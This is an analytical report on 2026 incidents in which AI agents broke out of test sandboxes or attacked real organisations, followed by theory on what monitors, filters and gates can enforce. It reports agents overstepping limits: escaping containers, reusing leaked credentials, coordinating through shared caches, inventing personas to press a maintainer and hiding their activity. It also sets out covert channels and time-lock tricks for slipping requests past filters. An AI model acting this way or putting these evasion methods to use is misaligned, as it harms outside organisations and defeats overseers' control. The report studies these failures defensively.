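Artifactory also kept keys and code that should have disappeared when a run ended. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found what earlier agents had left there and used it to become administrators again. Destroying a container after each run doesn't help much if what the agent learned is still on a server that the next agent can read.

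The number of agents also matters, because a risk that looks acceptable for one agent can be unacceptable for thousands. If 20,000 agents each have a one in a million chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, about 20 escape on average. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rates and agents that search for flaws don't escape at random. Once one agent has posted its method, the others no longer need to find the flaw themselves.

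### Is sandboxing enough?

Some security specialists doubt that ordinary sandboxes can hold the newest models. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who set GPT-5.6-Cyber against an off-the-shelf virtual machine and concluded that the machine wasn't enough to contain the model because it had too many features an agent could attack. Even running the machine with a display added some. The OpenAI incident doesn't directly confirm this, since OpenAI's report describes agents getting out of containers but not escaping from a virtual machine to the hardware beneath it.

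Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did (quoted in Willison, 2026). Personal agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents. Combined with a message that hijacks any agent that reads it, this would make a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next.

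A worm of this kind could spread without breaking any sandbox, because each agent would only read and send messages it was allowed to. It would keep spreading if each hijacked agent hijacked more than one other on average. If each writes to 20 others and 10% of them obey, each hijacks two more, and the tenth generation has 1,024 agents. If only 4% obey, each hijacks 0.8 on average and the worm dies out. Defences against prompt injection can therefore stop a worm without being perfect, but they have to keep the share of agents that obey below a threshold that falls as agents gain more contacts.

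In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) mentions OpenAI research showing that models will pass on self-copying injections, but notes that nobody has seen one in the wild. The agents in OpenAI's tests had similar goals and mostly ran on the same model, which probably made them more likely to cooperate than assistants working for strangers.

The opposing view is that OpenAI's sandbox failed because the company neglected ordinary security. Docker's *17,600 Actions* treats the security of agents as a systems problem. It recommends credentials limited to the task, separate permissions for reading and writing, and logs that connect one agent's activity across runs. Docker has a reason to prefer this diagnosis, since it sells tools for running software in containers. But much of the record supports the diagnosis, and Green himself criticises OpenAI for ignoring the sighting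 in May and leaving a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched. The table lists the main weaknesses with the usual precautions against them, and gives a judgment of how much each precaution would have helped.

| Weakness | Ordinary precaution | Likely effect on the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shared a credential and storage | Separate credentials and storage for each run | Large, if it had also covered storage that needed no login |
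| The package server had unknown flaws and an internet connection | A server with no outside connection, stocked in advance | Large, because it would have closed the agents' main way out |
| Credentials were exposed in public files | Searching for exposed credentials and cancelling them | Some delay, at least |
| OpenAI left a known kernel flaw unpatched | Prompt patching | None, because agents used it only later, against OpenAI |
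| OpenAI didn't act fully on warnings in May and June | Stopping the run until someone could explain the activity | Large, because it would have come weeks before the attack |

All the precautions in the table existed before 2026. CoSAI's distinction between what an agent can reach and what it may do there also applies. The agents needed access to Artifactory only to install packages, but the server let them do more.

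Ordinary security practice, applied fully and on time, would probably have prevented this attack. But OpenAI missed several basic steps even though it employs security specialists and knew it was testing models on their ability to break into systems. Thousands of agents can search around the clock for one mistake among many correct settings. Most items in the table also wouldn't stop Green's worm, because personal agents such as email assistants have to exchange messages to be useful and can't be disconnected the way a package server can.

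### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first closed the routes the agents had used. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running and made every workload in the affected research environment run in a small virtual machine, which at first had no outbound network access. It also removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and it moved their weights to restricted storage.

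The longer-term design puts two layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and another at the cluster of machines it runs on. Neither the workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet, directly or through another service, although some may use a store of saved web pages. The two layers address shared faults if they don't depend on the same software or credentials. The web store needs care because it is another service that agents are allowed to use.

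OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets and the first command that agents ran on its servers, so a response that took an hour would have left plenty of time. Such a response would have been less useful against the message board, where agents sent over 1,000 messages in the first three hours.

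The pause rule may matter more than the speed. Responders now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop it. The rule will interrupt more research, and it will last only if OpenAI keeps accepting those interruptions. The company is also working on stopping tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

The changes to training address the motive. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Rewarding a model for stopping is hard because someone has to know which tasks are broken, and OpenAI still can't say how many of the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible rather than very hard. If it rewards stopping too freely, it will train models to give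 up on problems they could have solved.

Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI published its plan on 26 August. OpenAI's report lists several measures under "changes made" but describes them as being developed or expanded. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the changes, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

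## Tests in which stated limits were not enforced

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by breaking out of a network that OpenAI had tried to close. In several other tests in 2026, agents attacked real organisations without having to break out. Their instructions described a simulation or a closed network, but their machines were connected to the internet.

### Irregular's test environments

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

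The six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve hidden data from another machine, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, provided the environments. Anthropic's prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the data. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its products, though the models still had their safety training.

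Other developers' models got out of Irregular's environments in the same way. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were also told they had no internet access. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini wasn't supposed to be able to get online either.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
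| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems | Suspected it early, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded late in the run that the target was real, and stopped |
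| OpenAI model | Broke into a real website and used credentials it found there | Apparently mistook the site for part of the simulation |
| Google's Gemini | Broke into three companies' systems | Stopped on realising that the companies were real |

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular traced that incident to the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. If so, Meta's model also had an unintended internet connection. The shared fault doesn't establish what Meta had told the model or whether the model realised its target was real.

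Several of the break-ins began when an invented company name matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the model helps a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular gave the model the invented name and the internal addresses of the target, but its background check had missed the real domain. The models kept to the internal addresses in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful, often after hundreds of steps, they attacked the real company, which had weak security.

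Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular for the open connection. A source told Sabin that such tests typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. That may explain why a developer wrote "no internet access" about a machine that was online.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and argues that they were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. This is a fair point about monitors that look for malicious behaviour, but if a test is meant to have no internet access, a much simpler monitor would be enough, because any connection to a public address is a fault.

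Irregular's account is also hard to check. Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic reports that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The Record quotes a critic who complained that the post gave no dates and that outsiders couldn't test any of its claims.

The models that stopped did so only after they had broken in. The research model was the newest of the three Anthropic models involved. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Gemini behaved similarly to the research model, although the public account of its reasoning is much less detailed.

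Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, and published the package, which stayed public for about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic considers how far Mythos 5 went to be less than ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings, and plans more training on this.

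### The UK institute's tests

To measure what its agents could do with the resources of a human attacker, UK AISI gave them internet access, let them download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

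According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. It didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had therefore stated only part of the limit it intended, and nothing stopped an agent from crossing the rest.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI hadn't approved. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, however. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

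In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. Sol registered accounts with outside services and put attack code on a public server, but the setup didn't work.

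AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The team noticed up to three days after the first unauthorized action because AISI was not monitoring the test itself.

According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain whether the agents knew that the people were real. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. That could suggest it knew the person was real, though an agent that believed it was in an exercise would also have a reason to deceive a simulated reviewer.

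In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people*, Anthropic replied that the prompts had set no specific restrictions on internet use. AISI agrees that it gave no such instruction, and explains that it hadn't been clear before that models with alignment training needed one.

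### An impossible task and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, the testing company that had compared automatic reviewers for coding agents, tested whether agents would break rules when they couldn't finish a task. It used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and left on the safeguards built into the model's programming interface. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents had to find the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the prompt repeated the instruction never to stop or give up. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the test used 80 agents and ten problems, and that the agents had permission to look for answers on Epoch AI's site.

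On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live site for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch AI noticed the traffic, set up a decoy and opened a hotline where agents could write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

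The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the site. On 23 October, agents still reached the real site, and further blocks didn't stop them from reaching its contents. They also exchanged techniques through a shared store of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done before the attack on Hugging Face. From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to more tests with internet access and received over 65,000 further requests. Trajectory Labs also tried environments with no network, where agents disabled a mock network control in all three completed runs. Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November, as GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports.

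The number of requests makes the behaviour look more deliberate than it may have been, because one short program can send thousands. Trajectory Labs had also designed the task to provoke misconduct. Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed which models were involved, so the identification of Gemini relies on Trajectory Labs' account. The case still matters because the model's own safeguards were on and the task wasn't about hacking.

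Trajectory Labs has acknowledged that it should have asked Epoch AI's permission before the first test and that it had too few protections in place. According to *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* in Tom's Hardware, Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Its original plan depended on agents using a public website only in the ways a person would expect, but nothing in the network enforced that.

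### OpenAI's later disclosures

Malay Mail (2026) reports that in September outside researchers also discovered some 18,000 messages that thousands of OpenAI's agents had posted to DSEwiki, an openly editable German programming site. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and ways around the restrictions meant to contain them. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, wrote that her team believed OpenAI had known about the activity and hadn't disclosed it.

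Transluce, a group that studies AI oversight, found several cases from May and June in which agents trying to retrieve data turned to technical attacks when ordinary requests failed, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. One agent sent seven attack probes to the University of New Mexico's digital library while trying to get a photograph. Another sent 12 to Data USA, a source of education statistics. Transluce found no sign that either attempt worked.

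On 18 June, an OpenAI model that was gathering public medical research got into an Australian government portal of Medicare and pharmaceutical statistics and could read files that weren't public. Australian officials said the portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

Transluce worked from requests that had passed through a public web-scanning service, so it could see only part of what the agents did. It established that the behaviour occurred in ordinary data work, but not how often. In October, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had switched off monitoring during routine work.

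### From tests to ordinary products

Developers generally argue that these results are weak evidence about their products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did in the Irregular tests. OpenAI and AISI also stress that they had reduced the safeguards, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Anthropic's claim is plausible for much of what happened. Its product classifiers are meant to block malware, which would include the package that Mythos 5 published. They might be less useful against an agent that logs in with a password it found or writes to a maintainer under a false name, because those steps can resemble ordinary work. Replaying the six runs with the classifiers on would be a more convincing test, but Anthropic doesn't report having done this.

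Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. One model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. That is reassuring, although they may still have misbehaved to a lesser degree, and another language model invented the results of every tool call.

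The Trajectory Labs tests are the best evidence on the other side, showing that safeguards in a model's programming interface don't reliably keep an agent from probing a stranger's website. Few customers give an agent an impossible task and forbid it to stop, as these tests did, but many give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, for example because a file has moved. Transluce's cases suggest that this can be enough. At least some of those cases involved models in training, however, so they don't reliably show how products behave.

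Anthropic also gives some partners outside testing access to Mythos 5 without its cyber classifiers, so that they can use it for defensive work. The Irregular and AISI results apply more directly to those partners than to someone using Claude in a chat window. Anthropic is preparing separate guidance for the partners.

None of these tests gives a failure rate for ordinary use. Even Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 comes from hacking exercises, where the model is asked to attack something, and it counts only incidents that later reviews found.

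### Instructions as a guardrail

An instruction is the easiest guardrail to add, since a developer only has to write a sentence. After its incidents, Anthropic told outside testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").

If the network turns out to be open, an order not to use the internet still applies, but a statement that there is no internet access doesn't prohibit using it. The false statement also gives the model a reason to conclude that a real website is part of the simulation.

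The strength of that excuse depends on what the model finds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Say a model is 99% confident that it has no internet access, and then finds a realistic company website. If half of all simulations contain such a site, the chance that the access is real rises only from 1% to about 2% (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5)). But if the model finds something that only one simulation in 1,000 would contain, the chance rises to about 91% (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001)).

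Anthropic is therefore right that a realistic target alone proves little. Mythos 5 had much better evidence that it was not in a simulation, because it had dealt with a series of working outside services before it published its package. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' recklessness about real harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have interpreted the evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation.

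Better wording would probably have prevented some of the attacks. Opus 4.7 recognised the real company but had no instruction to leave it alone, and in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A list of permitted targets would have made that conclusion harder to reach. Anthropic based its advice on reviewing incidents, though, and hasn't published a comparison of the two phrasings. It is rerunning the models with small changes to their environments, which could provide one.

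Clear instructions don't guarantee compliance, either. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, a few sentences about authorisation reduced GPT-5.2's forbidden calls but didn't eliminate them. Instructions can also conflict. An agent told to respect other people's systems and never to give up has to break one of those instructions when the task is impossible, and a developer can't be sure which. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to confirm beforehand that a task can be solved.

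If a test doesn't need the internet, the network can block access regardless of what the model believes. Anthropic now wants outside testers to use sandboxes that connect only to the model, and to check this before every test. It acknowledges that it had relied largely on how the environment was configured, without clear instructions in the prompt or monitoring that could intervene.

Some tests need internet access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports Irregular's claim that a model can't show its full cyber skills without it. A network rule can restrict which sites an agent reaches, but a site that offers tools may also let the agent post messages to strangers. AISI's agents used GitHub for both. Instructions have to cover much of what network rules can't distinguish, so Anthropic asks testers to give the same list of permitted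 targets and actions to both the agent and a monitor that can end the run.

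## What can be checked and enforced in principle

A monitor can end a run as soon as an agent contacts an address that isn't on an approved list. Ending a run just before the agent does something harmful is much harder. Better engineering could help somewhat, but computer scientists have proved that certain checkers and filters can't exist. How much each proof matters for a real agent depends on the proof's assumptions.

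### Checking a program before it runs

A harness could inspect every program an agent writes and try to determine, without running it, whether it would ever delete a file. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a perfect version of this check. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure gives the right answer for every program.

The proof starts with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a procedure called HALTS always got this right. A programmer could then write a program called CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program and uses HALTS to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If HALTS predicts that the program stops, CONTRARY loops forever. Otherwise, CONTRARY stops. When CONTRARY is run on its own text, it therefore loops if HALTS predicts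 that it stops, and stops if HALTS predicts that it loops. HALTS is wrong in both cases, so a procedure that is always right can't exist.

No program can perfectly detect whether other programs delete files, because such a detector could be used to solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a second program that runs P in a simulation with no access to real files, then deletes a file. The second program deletes a file if and only if P stops, so detecting the deletion would reveal whether P stops. The same argument works for other behaviours. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply this result to models that write code, and conclude that no filter can reliably decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible.

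The theorem rules out a single procedure that can handle all programs, but many particular programs are easy to check, especially short ones without loops. Real computers also have limited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A program that takes no outside input and returns to an earlier state of its memory will repeat itself forever, and a checker could in principle watch for the repeat. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this doesn't help in practice. It is more useful to check what a program does within a time limit. Running a program in a sandbox for a minute shows whether it deletes a file in that minute, although it may behave differently later or on another machine.

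A checker can also reject every program it can't prove harmless in the relevant way. It then never passes a bad program, but it refuses some harmless ones. Rice's theorem guarantees these false refusals, because it rules out a checker that always answers and makes no mistakes of either kind. The theorem doesn't determine how many there will be. Li's ShellPlan, which rejects any command it can't analyse, reduced the number of completed tasks mainly with smaller models. A capable agent can rewrite a rejected program in a simpler form, so this kind of strictness may block less useful work as models improve.

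### Watching a program as it runs

A reference monitor is software that intercepts each of a program's actions before it takes effect and can stop the program, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. An operating system's sandbox works in roughly this way.

Schneider (2000) found in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties". A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can repair it. "The agent never connects to this address" is one, because the violation happens at the moment of connection. Basin et al. (2012) give the example of access rules that depend on a program's history. A ban on using the internet after opening the customer database would be such a rule.

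A monitor can't tell when the rule "every payment eventually gets a confirmation" has been broken, because a missing confirmation may still be on its way, so the rule is not a safety property. A one-hour deadline lets the monitor detect a violation, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. therefore distinguish between actions that a monitor can block and those it can only observe. The distinction also matters for coding agents, since a harness can block the command that starts a program but has little control over what the program does next.

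The rule "nothing harmful ever happens" has the form of a safety property ("this never happens"), but it is hard to enforce because the monitor has to recognise a harmful action in time. A monitor can enforce a rule about addresses just by checking each address against a list. Judging whether an upload is harmful also requires facts that aren't in the action itself, such as what the user agreed to, and some of the consequences may not have happened yet.

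Even the address rule covers less than it seems to. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet, but the agent got out through the package server. The monitor enforced the rule, but the rule was narrower than what OpenAI wanted.

Some policies can only be checked by comparing different possible runs of a program. *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of information flow, meaning whether a secret influences something that other people can see. A program that reads a password and then prints "done" reveals nothing if it does this for every password. If it prints "done" only for passwords that begin with A, the output reveals that the first letter is A. A monitor that sees only the program's actions can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in what the program would have done with another password. The monitor could enforce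 a stricter rule, such as no output after reading a password, but this would also block the harmless program.

### Leaks through permitted channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. Suppose a customer runs someone else's tax program on private financial records, and the program has to send its owner a bill. If the program can charge any amount in whole cents from $10.00 to $20.23, its choice among the 1,024 possible bills can carry 10 bits of information about the customer. Blocking unexpected messages wouldn't help, because the bill is expected.

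Lampson also considered storage that another program can read, and "covert channels" not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy a shared computer is. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* adds that the customer will generally have no sign of a leak.

Agents left files for one another on OpenAI's package server, which made it a storage channel. Restricting the server to downloads would have closed that channel, but which files an agent downloaded, and when, could still carry information to anyone who saw the server's logs.

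When a developer can't close a channel that leaks data, slowing it down may be enough. At one bit an hour, a 256-bit secret key takes almost 11 days to leak, while a one-gigabyte database takes about 900,000 years. Rate limits therefore protect large secrets much better than small ones. They also slow legitimate work, and the developer has to know about a channel before limiting it.

### Filters that judge text by its meaning

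Glukhov and colleagues define a filter as a function that passes permitted texts unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one. Whether a text is permitted may depend on its form, such as whether it contains words from a list, or on its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit tax fraud. For filters based on meaning, they also require that if a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode.

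If the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and the filter doesn't know which encodings the user has, then a filter that meets the requirement must permit everything or nothing. For example, some encoding turns a soup recipe into a forbidden text and the forbidden text into the recipe. The user may have asked for that encoding, and then the recipe would be the forbidden text in disguise. The filter can't rule this out, so it has to forbid the recipe, and the same argument applies to every other text.

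The proof is valid, but it treats the possibility of a hidden meaning as grounds for blocking. A working filter estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and very few soup recipes hide a harmful message. The code in the example would also be useless to most attackers, because they would already need the forbidden text to write it. They need a general method such as encryption, which usually produces gibberish. A filter can block gibberish, though it will also refuse some harmless text.

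The result also applies only to filters that see just the output. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't cover a filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Such a filter may see the instructions for the code, but if those instructions are a program, it faces the problem of working out what a program does.

Splitting a request can defeat even a filter that judges form. In the extreme case Glukhov and colleagues describe, the filter permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". A user can still get a forbidden text one bit at a time, in separate conversations. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 questions. This works only if the model can produce the same forbidden text every time and nothing blocks the questions. A provider could prevent it by approving a fixed set of questions and answers in advance, but the system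 would then be only a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a better filter to solve it.

### Filters weaker than the model

Providers want filters that use much less compute than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

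The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone who knows only n has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

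Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver has to start with 2 and square ten times, taking the remainder after division by 77 each time, and ends with 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, so the solver can't find p and q by trial, and the maker can choose t to make the solution take as long as they like.

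In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. Language models choose words partly at random, so the attacker uses these bits in place of a model's usual random ones to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

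The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that harmless prompts vary widely, and that the filter is much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internals when checking prompts, and must pass nearly all harmless prompts. These latter assumptions fairly describe the conditions under which many commercial filters operate.

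It is much less realistic to assume that a model looks for encrypted requests in the choice of words and obeys them. Ball and colleagues built this behaviour into the model in their proof. They acknowledge that it is contrived, but respond that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical to steal over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a system for running programs that control digital money. That is a good reason not to dismiss such results, but it doesn't show how often contrived weaknesses become real.

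Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter can fail to recognise harmful outputs even when it has more computing power than the model. The harm in these outputs depends on a hidden puzzle, so the filter can't recognise it without solving the puzzle. Their more ordinary example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. A filter could scan the whole plan and still miss its effects.

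They conclude from these theorems that judgment can't be separated from intelligence, so safety has to come from inside the model. That conclusion goes further than the proofs, which show only that some models defeat every fast outside filter. The theorems also don't cover a probe like Anthropic's, which reads the model's internal numbers. Once a model has decoded a hidden request, those numbers may reflect the request's meaning, so a probe could catch what an outside filter of the same speed would miss, though only experiments can show whether it does. The theorems don't weaken a sandbox either, because it can block a forbidden connection without decoding the hidden request that led an agent to attempt it.

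### Which rules a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory of monitors to agents that call tools. Its example is an assistant that sends emails and payments under three rules. The assistant must not email personal information to anyone not on an approved list, pay any recipient more than a set amount in a day, or send anything after the user has withdrawn permission.

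Ray's "gate" allows, blocks or replaces each action the agent proposes, based on that action and a record of the actions that have already taken effect. A gate is "sound" if the policy holds whatever the agent proposes. It is "transparent" if it changes nothing in a run that would have complied without it. Blocking every action makes a gate sound but not transparent, and allowing every action does the reverse.

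The main theorem is that a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is good enough to recognise every permitted history. When both conditions hold, the gate blocks any action that would break the policy. No gate can be both sound and transparent if, for example, the policy is that every payment must eventually be confirmed. To be transparent, the gate has to allow a payment that will be confirmed later, and to be sound, it has to block one that never will be. It can't tell them apart when the agent proposes the payment, and it can't reverse the payment afterwards. Earlier researchers had shown that a monitor can enforce this policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but that works only for actions that can be delayed.

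The gate can also use yes-or-no facts from outside, which the theorem assumes are always correct. The daily limit needs only a running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent can't change. The rule about personal information requires correctly determining whether an email contains any, and in practice that determination comes from a judge that makes mistakes.

The halting problem also limits what an administrator can check about the rules themselves, such as whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no procedure can always answer this if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero, because two such counters are enough to imitate any program. If the counters only go up, and the rules compare each one with fixed numbers and keep different recipients' totals separate, a computer can find the answer. Such rules can still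 express spending limits, quotas and login requirements, so designers of rule languages for agents have a good reason to keep those languages simple.

### When a fallible judge decides

For rules that depend on meaning, the gate has to trade missed violations against false blocks. The information available limits how good that trade-off can be, and more information can raise the limit, but combining judges that use the same information cannot. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions, where the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge given only the action can do no better than chance at telling the two apart. When judges were also given the instruction's source, one with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier about 97% of the time, but a smaller one did so only 56% of the time (counting ties as half).

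Ray also tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's filter for harmful content. On 60 tool calls he had put together, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. On material from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, it flagged only 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' tasks.

The AgentDojo figure comes from 35 attack goals, of which the filter caught 19, so the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. The filter also received each goal as a bare sentence, without the conversation or tool call around it. A sentence asking for a payment can be an attack or an ordinary request, and the text alone may not show which. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how the filter would perform inside an agent, but it supports Ray's point that a filter built to recognise harmful subjects may be little use for recognising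 unauthorised actions.

A developer can try to turn a judge's scores into a guarantee by testing the judge on known violations and setting the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. The method Ray uses works with any judge, as long as future violations resemble the ones in the test. But risk builds up over a run, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. To keep the risk for a run of 20 actions below 5%, Ray's basic method allows a miss rate of only 0.25% per action. With fewer than 399 known violations to test on, only a threshold that blocks everything meets this target. A version that tests whole runs avoids dividing the 5% among the actions, but it requires collecting enough runs.

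Ray's own test had too few violations even for single actions. At a 5% target, all 23 judges he tested had to block everything. At 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable tasks. The guarantee also fails if an attacker changes what the judge sees. When Ray added a short false claim of approval to the violations, the share missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

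Ray then put judges in front of a working agent, a small open-weight model, and ran it 949 times under each condition on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The lenient gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance. The strict gate clearly worked, but mostly by preventing the agent from acting. In the simulated office, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the strict gate still reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

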